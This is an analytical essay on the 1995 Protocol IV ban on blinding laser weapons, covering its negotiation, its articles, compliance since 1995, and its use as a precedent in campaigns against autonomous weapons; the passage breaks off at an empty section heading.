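# The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons

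## How states came to ban blinding lasers in 1995

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995, before any army had such weapons in general use, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite it as proof that governments can outlaw a weapon before it is widely used. Human Rights Watch, in *Precedent for Preemption*, urges states to build on it. Critics answer that the two kinds of weapon have too little in common for the protocol to serve as a precedent.

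An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners also call such weapons "killer robots", and diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems". States have discussed them in the same forum that produced the laser ban, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* describes the CCW as an umbrella treaty, with rules on particular weapons in separate protocols and room for states to add new ones. The first three protocols covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The laser ban is Protocol IV. States parties adopt protocols at periodic Review Conferences, and only if no state party objects. Any of them can therefore veto a new protocol, and in 1995 the outcome depended on the United States.

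The debates on both weapons draw on two older ideas in the laws of war. The first is the prohibition of unnecessary suffering, which protects combatants, whom an enemy may otherwise lawfully kill, from injury beyond what a military purpose requires. It goes back to the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Carnahan (1996), in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, explains that terrible injuries do not by themselves make a weapon illegal. Lawyers have to weigh the injuries against the weapon's military advantage, and states have never agreed on a scale for doing so. The second idea is the Martens Clause, a treaty rule that people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific law applies.

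### A weapon few governments believed in

Armies have used lasers for decades to measure the distance to a target and to mark it for guided bombs. Even a low-energy laser can irreversibly damage the eye, because the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina. *Blinded by the Light* (McCall 1997) cites reports of at least 23 major laser exposure accidents in the US military by 1984. These accidents may have suggested the idea of using lasers to blind people. From the mid-1970s, American manufacturers worked on lasers meant to attack sensors, gunsights and eyes. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) reports an estimate that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995 without fully fielding a single system.

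Laser weapons may have been used against people's eyes in two wars before the ban, though neither case amounted to general use. Britain fitted a "Laser Dazzle Sight" to warships in the early 1980s, and McCall found conflicting official statements on whether crews had used it against Argentine pilots in the Falklands War. In September 1995, Human Rights Watch quoted a US military intelligence centre that thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war.

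Sweden was the first government to propose a ban, in 1973, but little came of it, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland brought a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross, suggesting that existing law might already forbid the use of lasers to blind people. A few states with an interest in the weapons opposed it, and the others barely discussed it. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), the vast majority of states did not know of the research and thought the weapons were science fiction. They had heard of military lasers only as part of the American plan for missile defence in space. The conference settled for a general appeal to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the issue again at the United Nations between 1986 and 1988,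 but other states still showed little interest.

The US Army drew a different lesson from these failures. On 29 September 1988 its Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior lawyer, signed a legal opinion that the ICRC reprints as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). It was prepared by W. Hays Parks, the government lawyer who would defend the American position for the next decade. The opinion concluded that an army may lawfully use a laser to blind an enemy soldier. It argued that injury by laser is "more humane" than injury by shell fragments, bullets or mines, which also destroy eyes but frequently kill as well. It added that many ordinary wounds outlast the war, and that no rule obliges states to design weapons whose effects wear off. It also argued that the Swedish proposal would produce an inconsistency, since an enemy could lawfully blind a soldier riding on a tank by aiming a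 rangefinder at the tank, but could not aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

Parks also took the diplomatic record as evidence that states considered blinding legal. They had repeatedly declined to ban the weapon, and he argued that nobody would need a new rule if blinding were already illegal. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because a government can ask for an explicit rule without admitting that the conduct is legal. Sweden had told the General Assembly in 1987 that one could argue existing principles already prohibited such methods, and that states should write those principles down to make them effective.

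### The expert meetings

After the 1986 conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, began searching military journals and found that blinding lasers did seem to be in development. It held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991.

The first meeting, in June 1989, brought together laser engineers, soldiers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. The ICRC asked them whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons on any scale, whether the weapons would blind most of the people they hit, and whether existing law covered them. The experts recommended further study. The second meeting, in mid-1990, covered the technical and medical details. The meetings showed that a laser sold as a dazzler, a device meant to impair vision only temporarily, would blind at closer range. No designer could guarantee a safe distance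 on a battlefield.

In November 1990 the ICRC held a third meeting, at which surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. It did so because opponents of regulation kept saying that it was better to be blinded than killed, and no worse to be blinded than to lose a limb. The first claim holds only if a laser replaces a weapon that would have killed. Peters, who attended the Vienna conference for Human Rights Watch, points out that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, so for many of the soldiers a laser would hit, the realistic alternative was a wound that heals. Soldiers blinded by a laser never return to duty. Sight supplies 80 to 90 percent of a person's sensory stimulation, and there is no prosthesis for a lost eye.

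The fourth meeting, in April 1991, considered the law. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether the rule against unnecessary suffering already forbade blinding by laser, but the vast majority wanted a specific treaty rule and thought a new CCW protocol was the sensible place for it. In a 1995 campaign brochure, the ICRC declared that blinding as a method of warfare violated existing law. Carnahan, a retired US Air Force lawyer, said this was the first time the ICRC had publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as illegal, and he thought it was wrong about the law. He was hardly neutral (a Lieutenant Colonel B.M. Carnahan had coordinated the 1988 opinion for the Air Force), but the ICRC's own experts had also disagreed on the question. The meetings gave much stronger support to a new rule than to the claim that one already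 existed.

Governments were still slow to respond. The ICRC prepared a resolution for the next Red Cross conference in 1991, but the organisers suspended the conference. Doswald-Beck, then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, gives several reasons for the lack of interest. Officials saw no urgency in a weapon they had never encountered, and many disliked adding to the laws of war on principle. They accepted that armies must spare civilians, but struggled with the idea of limiting what soldiers may do to each other in battle. It was also hard to argue for banning blinding lasers because they do not kill and can be aimed precisely.

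### How lasers got onto the agenda

The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came from a push for stricter rules on landmines. By 1993, public anger over mine injuries to civilians had led France, and then 29 states together, to ask for a Review Conference of the CCW to strengthen its protocol on mines. Sweden pressed hard for wording that would also allow new protocols, and got an indirect sentence that did not mention lasers. Most governments did not want to be distracted from mines. Government experts met four times to prepare for the conference, but did not set aside a session for new proposals until the third meeting, in August 1994. Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a text on lasers. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke supported a ban on using lasers to blind, though many wanted wording that would keep laser rangefinders and target markers legal.

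The ICRC's volume of expert reports was too long for officials to read, so in September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*. The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. A companion paper answered the standard objections, including the one that compared blinding with killing. ICRC delegates visited capitals, and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies lobbied their own politicians.

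The World Medical Association supported a ban in April 1995, and the World Blind Union, the Blinded Veterans Association and an international veterans' association also called for one. Former soldiers and blind people could speak about the injury with more authority than lawyers could. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all passed resolutions supporting a ban in the first half of 1995. In each case the clause on lasers was part of a resolution on landmines, an issue that had far more public attention.

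At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries and the ICRC backed a protocol, and the chairman had a draft text to send to Vienna. France and Britain had worries about the wording, but only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

### Two products and a change of mind in Washington

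In the spring of 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco offered a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87 or "Portable Laser Disturber", at an arms fair in South-East Asia. According to the sales leaflet, one of its major applications was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy soldier, especially one aiming through an optical sight. At about the same time the US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a laser to be mounted on an M16 rifle. The Army described it as a device for finding and jamming enemy optics, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, and the Army's lawyers had not ruled out using it that way.

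Campaigners found the news discouraging, but Doswald-Beck thinks it helped them. Ministries that had thought blinding lasers were a distant prospect now had a sales leaflet in front of them. The two products also supported the experts' warning that such a small, portable weapon would spread to many armies. Inter Press Service reported from Vienna the fear that mass production would also put blinding lasers in the hands of separatists or terrorists.

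The American reversal took about nine months. Around the turn of the year, Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums wrote to the administration to ask it to support a ban. President Clinton replied on 1 February that talks on lasers would divert attention from landmines. Peters found this unconvincing because the three legislators were leaders of the campaign against landmines. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had sent three experimental lasers to Somalia, where the commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to use them for dazzling or flash-blinding.

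In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published a report that named ten American laser weapon programmes, several of them previously unknown to the public, and warned that a decision on whether to produce the LCMS was due in June. The report drew on an Army legal review obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Doswald-Beck, the report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC prompted a high-level study inside the Department of Defense. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry asking for a policy against deliberate blinding.

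The Army went ahead with the LCMS in the meantime. On 31 August it awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 working units and 25 training units, by Peters's figures (Arkin's are lower), as part of a programme for roughly 2,500. The next day Perry announced that the Department of Defense prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" (eyesight without magnifying optics) and would support negotiations to prohibit their use. The same statement called other lasers "absolutely vital" to the American military. Five weeks later, with the Vienna talks nearly finished, the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS.

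### Three weeks in Vienna

The Review Conference opened on 25 September 1995. Landmines were its main business, and Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the committee on lasers, set aside just four half-day sessions for the new protocol. China's position was unknown, as it had said only that the conference should concentrate on mines. Hoffmann and several governments had approached China before the conference, and at the first session, on 26 September, the Chinese delegate said that his country was ready to negotiate.

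American wording shaped the definition of the banned weapon, but the delegates spent most of their effort on a rule against using other lasers to blind people. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face a war crimes charge. Germany replied that the conference ought to worry about potential victims before potential war criminals, and proposed a ban on ordering troops to blind people. China objected that this was too weak because it would not cover a soldier who acted on his own initiative. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations met informally at Sweden's request and replaced the prohibition with a duty on states to take precautions. Doswald-Beck could not say how they arrived at the final text. The full committee saw it on 5 October and nobody contested it, although many governments said they had wanted something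 stricter. Austria won a ban on transferring blinding laser weapons, but a ban on producing them failed because opponents said it would need inspections that the conference had no time to negotiate.

The talks on landmines collapsed, so the laser protocol was the only agreement the Vienna session produced. The collapse may have made delegates more willing to accept an imperfect text, though no participant says so directly in their account.

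### What made the difference

The ICRC's work and Sweden's persistence explain why 25 countries supported a draft in January 1995, and without them there would have been nothing to adopt. But adoption required consensus, so no number of supporters could have overridden an American objection. The US change of position between February and September was therefore decisive, and any explanation of the ban has to account for it.

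Outside pressure clearly started the process. The report of May 1995 and the letters from Congress brought to Perry a question that Army lawyers and programme offices had handled among themselves. Weak support within the military also helps explain why he gave way. Peters reports that Perry found few senior officers who thought blinding was either useful or proper. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon policy official, said that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for the weapon. It also needed a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weakened the beam, and the operator could not easily tell whether a shot had worked. The contract of 31 August shows that part of the Army still wanted the LCMS, but the generals were not prepared to defend it.

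A ban also served American interests. American troops depended on binoculars and gunsights more than most of their likely enemies did, and magnifying optics concentrate a laser beam on the eye. A Marine Corps paper had warned that Marines who looked through such devices towards an enemy with lasers risked permanent blindness. Norinco's leaflet showed that a company was making lasers that could do this. A Pentagon spokesman, explaining the end of the LCMS, cited a chance to stop the spread of a new and dangerous weapon.

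States also agreed to the ban because it was narrow. Stop Killer Robots (2014), the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, says that many of the major military powers joined because the ban was confined to anti-personnel lasers. Sweden had been willing since at least 1987 to leave anti-equipment lasers out of a ban, so accepting that limit was a small concession. The further exemption for lasers aimed at optical equipment, which negotiators added on the evening of 3 October, was a larger one.

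Parks and Doswald-Beck, who were on opposite sides of the negotiations, disagree about much of this history. *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1998) describes their accounts of the Vienna talks as partially diverging. Parks attributed the failures of the 1980s to states not wanting a ban, while Doswald-Beck thought states had not heard of the weapon. The rapid growth in support once the ICRC had circulated its evidence favours her reading. In a memorandum of 1 November 1995, Parks argued that the parties had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Doswald-Beck, however, records that several states declared in committee on 6 October that they understood the protocol to ban blinding as a method of warfare. Parks's own government rejected his interpretation. In May 1996 Perry wrote to Evans that both the CCW and Pentagon policy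 prohibited using a laser designed to blind permanently, even against a single enemy soldier.

The United States did not concede that blinding people with lasers had been unlawful all along. Lodal's explanation of the new policy began with the words "whether legal or not".

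## What the laser ban covers and how well it has held

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which states adopted in Vienna, has four short articles. It bans a kind of weapon, not the act of blinding someone, and most disagreements about its reach come from that choice.

### The four articles

Article 1 forbids states to use laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone, whether a government or an armed group. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Austria proposed the transfer clause to stop states that had joined from supplying the weapons to states that had not. According to Peters, no earlier treaty had outlawed both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

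The dispute over Article 1 was about the word "specifically", which came from the Pentagon's new policy. The American delegates took the strictest position, that a laser was "specifically designed" to blind even if blinding was only one of its functions. France took the word to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser that could also jam a gunsight. Laser Focus World's *French seek blinding-laser-weapons ban* (1995) reported that the French government wanted to ban blinding but keep its other military lasers. Britain preferred "primarily". Doswald-Beck records that the ICRC's delegate objected to basing a prohibition on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and urged the conference to write the American meaning into the text. The delegates had agreed by 5 October, and the ban covers lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of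 their combat functions", for permanent blinding.

Whether the ban covers a weapon still depends on what the weapon is for, and the ministry that orders it usually decides how to describe its purpose. Human Rights Watch (1995) noted that the US military described all ten of its laser programmes as ways of disrupting optical equipment, though all ten appeared able to blind people. Peters thought lawyers should ask whether a weapon's function is to attack eyesight, whatever its designers say they intended.

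Article 2 applies to every military laser. States must take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people, including by training their troops. Some delegates mentioned informally that states could also buy eye-safe rangefinders, as a few armies were already doing. The United States later attached a declaration that commanders should answer only for what they could reasonably have known at the time (Dutch Treaty Database, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*).

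Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. It sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200 on the Snellen scale. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet (6 metres) away to see what a normally sighted person can see from 200 feet (61 metres). The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have excluded many serious injuries.

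The ICRC brought Professor John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, to Vienna to argue against using a visual acuity scale to define blindness. He said the scale measures how blurred a person's sight is, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. He recommended describing the disability in words. A few delegations insisted on a number so that they could establish whether someone had violated the protocol, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The compromise definition includes both a description and a number. Because the measurement uses both eyes, a soldier who loses the sight of one eye but keeps good sight in the other does not seem to count as permanently blind.

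### What the negotiators left out

The ICRC first proposed the sentence "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have applied to any weapon. Several governments were ready to ban blinding by laser but not blinding in general. Most would have accepted a rule against using any laser to blind as a method of warfare, but Britain and the United States would not. Britain said the rule would force it to restrict the normal use of its lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. The United States also called "method of warfare" ambiguous. Doswald-Beck traces this objection to trouble the phrase had caused the Americans over the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Peters found the objection weak because many treaties already used the phrase.

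The fear that soldiers would be prosecuted for accidents was probably exaggerated. The January draft already exempted incidental blinding, and both criminal law and the laws of war contain offences that depend on intent. But the two governments could block the protocol, and they got it to place the duty on states rather than on individual soldiers. When Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that the protocol prohibited deliberate blinding anyway, the United States objected.

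Ten states supported banning production, but the chairman, Hoffmann, agreed with the four opponents that a ban would need inspections. Austria also proposed an article on compliance that would have had the parties consult one another about any problem in interpreting or applying the protocol. India strongly supported it and other states had no real objection, but the delegates ran out of time while arguing over Article 2. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol provides for no inspections or sanctions and does not stop states from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers.

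The protocol also has no clause on the kinds of conflict it covers. Delegates agreed that it should apply to civil wars and planned to copy the wording of the new landmine protocol, but the landmine talks collapsed before that wording was agreed. A later amendment to the CCW extended the protocol to civil wars, and ninety states had accepted the amendment by March 2025, according to the UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025). Whether the protocol applies in peacetime is less clear. Germany, Canada and about a dozen other states have declared that they will observe it in peacetime too, but China and Russia have not.

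### Five lasers

The ban most clearly covers a rifle-mounted laser built to blind infantry. An army may not fire it at even one enemy soldier, sell it, or give it away. This still applies if the laser has a second function, such as jamming sensors. The army may, however, build and store the weapon.

If a tank crew uses a laser rangefinder to measure the distance to an enemy vehicle and incidentally blinds the driver, this does not violate the protocol, provided that the crew's government took precautions. If an officer orders the crew to sweep the beam across soldiers' faces, Article 1 still does not apply, because the rangefinder was not designed to blind. But Doswald-Beck argues that Article 2 prohibits such an order, and she must be right, since a state cannot be taking all feasible precautions against blinding while its officers order it.

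An anti-optics laser is lawful when the target is a camera. The beam damages the sensor while the operator watches a screen, and if it also blinds a soldier nearby, the injury is incidental. When the target is a pair of binoculars, the beam passes through the lenses without damaging them and reaches the user's eye at greater intensity. Doswald-Beck and Peters both conclude that this blinding is deliberate, so Article 3's exemption for incidental blinding cannot excuse it. Arkin concludes that the letter of the law protects only the naked eye. The text supports Arkin, because Article 1 does not prohibit a laser designed solely to blind people through magnifying optics, and such a laser therefore needs no exemption. Doswald-Beck's stronger argument is that a laser able to blind a person using optics from several kilometres away can usually blind the naked eye from several hundred metres, so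 it would be hard to field one without endangering everybody else in view.

A dazzler is lawful if its designers meant it to impair vision temporarily, even if it can cause permanent injury at close range. In 2006 US Army lawyers reviewed five green lasers that soldiers wanted for warning drivers away from checkpoints in Iraq. The lasers could disorient a driver 200 metres away in daylight. Within 8 to 18 metres, depending on the model, a quarter of a second's exposure could injure the eye. The lawyers approved the lasers, reasoning that normal use would not permanently blind anyone. That depends on frightened soldiers judging distances correctly, so the training that Article 2 requires matters a great deal.

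A high-energy laser that kills by burning falls outside Article 1 because blinding is not one of its functions. Article 2 still applies, because even a reflection from a powerful laser can injure the eye. Armies are developing these lasers largely to shoot down drones. In February 2026 the US military used one in Texas to bring down a drone that turned out to belong to US Customs and Border Protection (Funk and Toropin 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). Lawyers have begun to examine particular models. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur 2026) compares the obligations of China, which developed the LY-1, with those of Indonesia, which has not joined the protocol.

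### The record since 1995

The two weapons that had alarmed governments in 1995 both disappeared. The Pentagon ordered an end to the LCMS on 5 October 1995 and announced the decision a week later, the day before the conference adopted the protocol. In 1996 Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from the market, but according to later accounts the company kept producing it until 2000 and made about 22. China had consented to the protocol in November 1998, but the protocol does not ban production. In 2003 North Korea reportedly aimed a ZM-87 at two American Apache helicopters. If so, China may have broken the ban on transfers, depending on when the weapon changed hands.

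The United Nations' official list, *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, has 111 parties. Russia and Britain joined in 1999. The United States did not consent to be bound until 21 January 2009, more than thirteen years after its delegates helped write the text. South Korea belongs to the CCW but has not accepted this protocol, and North Korea and Iran do not belong to the CCW.

Militaries remained interested in lasers aimed at the eyes after the ban. In July 1998, the month the protocol entered into force, Human Rights Watch (1998) complained that new American lasers were undermining the protocol's aims. One was reportedly a green dazzler for the Secret Service to defend the White House against light aircraft. American and British troops later used dazzlers in Iraq and Afghanistan. Vice, citing *Wired*, reports that friendly-fire incidents with lasers in Iraq in 2009 left one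 American soldier blind in one eye and sent three others out of the country for treatment. These injuries are the best-documented serious harm from military lasers since the ban. The incidents probably broke no rule, because the injuries were accidental and the loss of one eye does not meet Article 4's definition of permanent blindness.

Incidents between states are harder to judge, and they began before the protocol. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to endanger each other's forces with lasers in peacetime. Four incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft were reported that October and November, one of which injured a crew member's eyes. In April 1997 an American naval officer suffered a retinal injury while flying in a Canadian helicopter near the Russian freighter *Kapitan Man*. The injury was consistent with a laser, but the Pentagon could not establish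 where the beam had come from.

More recent cases follow a similar pattern. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding members of one of its crews. China replied that its sailors had used a hand-held device to measure speed and distance. In November 2025 the British defence secretary, John Healey, said that the Russian ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at air force pilots who were tracking it. No accuser has shown that the laser was designed to blind permanently, and the countries involved were not at war with each other, so Article 1 probably did not apply.

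Civilians with laser pointers account for many other reports. The US Federal Aviation Administration recorded 4,470 laser strikes on aircraft between January and July 2026, 24 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to AirPro News' *FAA Reports 24% Drop in Laser Strikes on Aircraft in 2026* (2026). The agency called the total "still too high", as Washenko (2026) reports in *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*. The problem is also serious enough among military crews that the US Air Force decided to issue protective eyewear, according to Cohen's *Air Force to issue protective eyewear as laser pointer incidents surge* (2023). An injury to a pilot therefore doesn't show, without other evidence, that a government is using a banned weapon.

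### Whether the ban came first

Supporters of the protocol often say that it prohibited a weapon nobody had yet deployed. Doswald-Beck called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had used on the battlefield. Yet one of her footnotes describes the British Laser Dazzle Sight as a blinding laser that had been in service. In January 1995 a British minister mentioned only tests of a system for temporary dazzling, since discontinued. *The Protocol On "Blinding Laser Weapons"* (Carnahan and Robertson, 1996) cites an article titled "Laser Weapon in Royal Navy Service", and the navy does seem to have carried the device on its ships. Whether it was a blinding laser weapon in the protocol's sense is less certain, because Article 1 would not cover a sight that Britain had designed only to dazzle.

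Besides the British sight, early cases included two American laser weapons, Stingray and Dazer. Arkin reports that American troops took prototypes of both to the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them. When the Vienna conference opened, the ZM-87 was already on sale and the LCMS was under contract. Human Rights Watch believed in September 1995 that no country had fielded such weapons "in significant numbers". The evidence supports Peters's statement that the ban came before "widescale deployment", but not the stronger claim that it came before any deployment.

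The laser ban was not the first preemptive ban since 1868, when the St. Petersburg Declaration banned small exploding bullets before they were in general use. In 1899, at The Hague, states prohibited projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas, which no army had yet used in war. They also prohibited expanding or "dum-dum" bullets, which flatten in the body, but British forces had already used those in India.

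The 1899 declaration against gas projectiles is a discouraging precedent. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the declaration did not cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. A narrowly worded preemptive ban had failed in the first major war in which the weapon looked useful. The ban on blinding lasers has not yet faced a comparable test.

### The treaty or a lack of demand

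No army is known to have made general use of blinding lasers since 1995, but the protocol alone does not explain this. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS before the protocol existed, and the United States did not join the protocol until 2009. In the years between, Perry's policy of September 1995 restrained the American military, which fielded no replacement designed to blind. The negotiations still mattered, since the Pentagon's spokesman linked the cancellation to the talks in Vienna.

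Much of the evidence suggests that demand was weak. In 1994 Brigadier General Jack Nix of the US Army Infantry School said that the only such lasers the United States had fielded were the two Stingrays it sent to the Gulf and later took apart. Peters adds that American forces already had guided weapons and superior guns, so blinding lasers would have contributed little in a large conventional war.

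There was some demand, though. Arkin reports that by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the Special Operations Command had all drawn up requirements for small, light laser weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later statement that there were no ascertainable military requirements for blinding.

The history of dazzlers is the best evidence that the ban itself had some effect. After 1995 armies still wanted lasers they could point at people's eyes. A laser that burns the retina is easier to build than one that reliably dazzles without doing harm, yet the American and British armies bought dazzlers, and American lawyers checked the distance at which they stopped being dangerous. Public revulsion and the awkwardness of blinding civilians at checkpoints would also have pushed the armies towards dazzlers, so the protocol was not the only cause. Most likely, weak demand made the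 ban easy to accept, and the ban and Perry's policy then steered the remaining demand towards weapons meant to dazzle.

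## The campaign to apply the laser model to autonomous weapons, and the talks since 2013

In November 2013 the states parties to the CCW agreed to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva the following May. Campaigners came to those talks with the blinding laser ban, a protocol to the same treaty, as a precedent. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, circulated a memorandum to delegates, *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014). Human Rights Watch later cited a version from April 2015, but the earliest known copy is dated May 2014.

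Mines Action Canada drew five lessons from the laser ban: states had already banned weapons preemptively, in 1868 and 1995; public revulsion can be reason enough for a ban; preemptive bans can work; such bans do not affect civilian or other military uses of a technology; and the ICRC and private organisations bring expertise that helps the negotiations.

The claim that preemptive bans work has the weakest evidence. Mines Action Canada credits Protocol IV with halting American and Chinese work on blinding lasers, but the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser before the protocol existed, and Norinco reportedly kept making the ZM-87 until 2000.

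Military considerations came up throughout the Vienna talks of 1995, where Britain and the United States shaped the text to protect their other lasers. This makes some of Mines Action Canada's other advice to delegates doubtful. It told them that the negotiators had put such considerations aside because the harm to people was so great, and that long discussions of the military usefulness of autonomous weapons should not overshadow the humanitarian issues.

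The political scientist Charli Carpenter used the memorandum to answer people who think autonomous weapons are inevitable. She was writing on the blog Duck of Minerva during one of the early Geneva meetings, probably the first. They argue that a campaign against the weapons distracts governments from more useful work, which for Michael Horowitz was staying ahead in an arms race and for Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman was programming the weapons to behave as humanely as possible. Carpenter replied that states had banned blinding lasers even though several countries had put money into them and they had "considerable military utility". She also cited the 1899 ban on expanding bullets.

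Carpenter's one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that states always deploy the weapons they can build. It is less help in judging how likely states are to give up a weapon they value, because the Pentagon itself came to doubt that blinding lasers had much military use.

### The five parallels

*Precedent for Preemption*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published in November 2015, gives the fullest version of the argument. It relies on the reports of the ICRC's expert meetings, the working papers of 1994 and the summary records of the Vienna conference. It identifies five concerns that critics raised about both weapons, and argues that these concerns helped persuade states to adopt Protocol IV. The similarity of the concerns is easier to show than their effect on any government's decision, because conference records contain delegates'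 public statements but seldom their governments' reasons.

The closest parallel between the two cases is the need for clear law. India told the Vienna conference that intentional blinding already violated the laws of war, and saw merit in a protocol for that reason. Sweden took the same view of the law, but argued in 1994 that a general principle "does not suffice" for deciding whether a particular new weapon is legal. Argentina wanted a protocol because no treaty dealt with laser weapons. Governments now disagree in much the same way about autonomous weapons. Some think the general rules on sparing civilians are adequate, and others want a treaty specifically on these weapons. The 1995 ban shows that states can agree on a new rule without settling what the existing ones meant.

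The parallel on proliferation is also strong. The ICRC's experts predicted in 1990 and 1991 that blinding lasers would inevitably spread if states allowed their development, because they were light and easy to transport. In Vienna the ICRC said a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Human Rights Watch compares these warnings with an open letter of July 2015, in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they require no rare materials. In both debates critics also feared that governments would use the weapons against demonstrators.

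Of these concerns, proliferation has the strongest link to an actual decision, because the Pentagon cited the chance to stop a dangerous weapon from spreading as a reason for cancelling its own laser. The ICRC's report on its 1991 meeting had warned rich countries that their monopoly would last 20 or 30 years at most. But this argument persuades only governments that expect to lose more from their enemies' weapons than they gain from their own. The United States was in that position with lasers because its troops' use of binoculars and gunsights made them vulnerable. The researchers' letter does not show that any leading military power is in that position with autonomous weapons.

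Japan, the Czech Republic and the European Union were among the many supporters in 1995 of a ban that would leave other military lasers alone, and the United States made the same condition. The protocol met that condition, and armies still guide bombs with lasers and surgeons still use them to correct eyesight. Human Rights Watch infers that a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise spare self-driving cars and remotely controlled drones. This seems right for civilian robots, but military equipment is a harder case, because autonomy may be one setting on a weapon that an army already owns, whereas a blinding laser is a separate device. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of existing defensive systems with modes in which they select and attack targets by themselves.

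Human Rights Watch puts the Martens Clause first among its parallels, but the evidence that it influenced governments in 1995 is thin. Doswald-Beck did urge the ICRC's experts to take the clause into account. In Vienna, the speakers who called blinding lasers "inhumane" and "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity" represented Human Rights Watch and the UN Development Programme. Among governments, Chile spoke of preventing "inhumane technologies", and China praised the ban in similar terms after the conference adopted it.

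A European Parliament resolution echoes the clause most clearly. Human Rights Watch dates the resolution to June 1995 in its text and to 4 December in its footnotes. The later date must be right, because the resolution urges governments to ratify a protocol that did not exist until October. The Parliament had supported a ban earlier in the year, but this resolution came too late to have influenced the negotiators.

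There is better evidence about the public conscience on autonomous weapons than there was on lasers. In a Future of Life Institute survey published in October 2026, 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, though the institute itself favours such a treaty. People were appalled by the injury a blinding laser causes, whereas their objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine decides whom to kill.

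Danger to civilians is the weakest parallel between lasers and autonomous weapons. The case for Protocol IV was mainly about the suffering of soldiers, although the ICRC also warned that mass-produced lasers could blind large numbers of soldiers or civilians. The Vienna conference dealt mainly with landmines, and several of the statements that Human Rights Watch quotes seem to belong to that debate. Mexico was speaking about mines as well as lasers when it mentioned the suffering of civilians, and Denmark's hope for stricter provisions to protect civilian populations fits mines better than lasers. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons threaten civilians far more than lasers did, so humanitarian arguments should count for more this time. That may well be true, but the laser ban does little to support it.

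### From informal talks to a draft text

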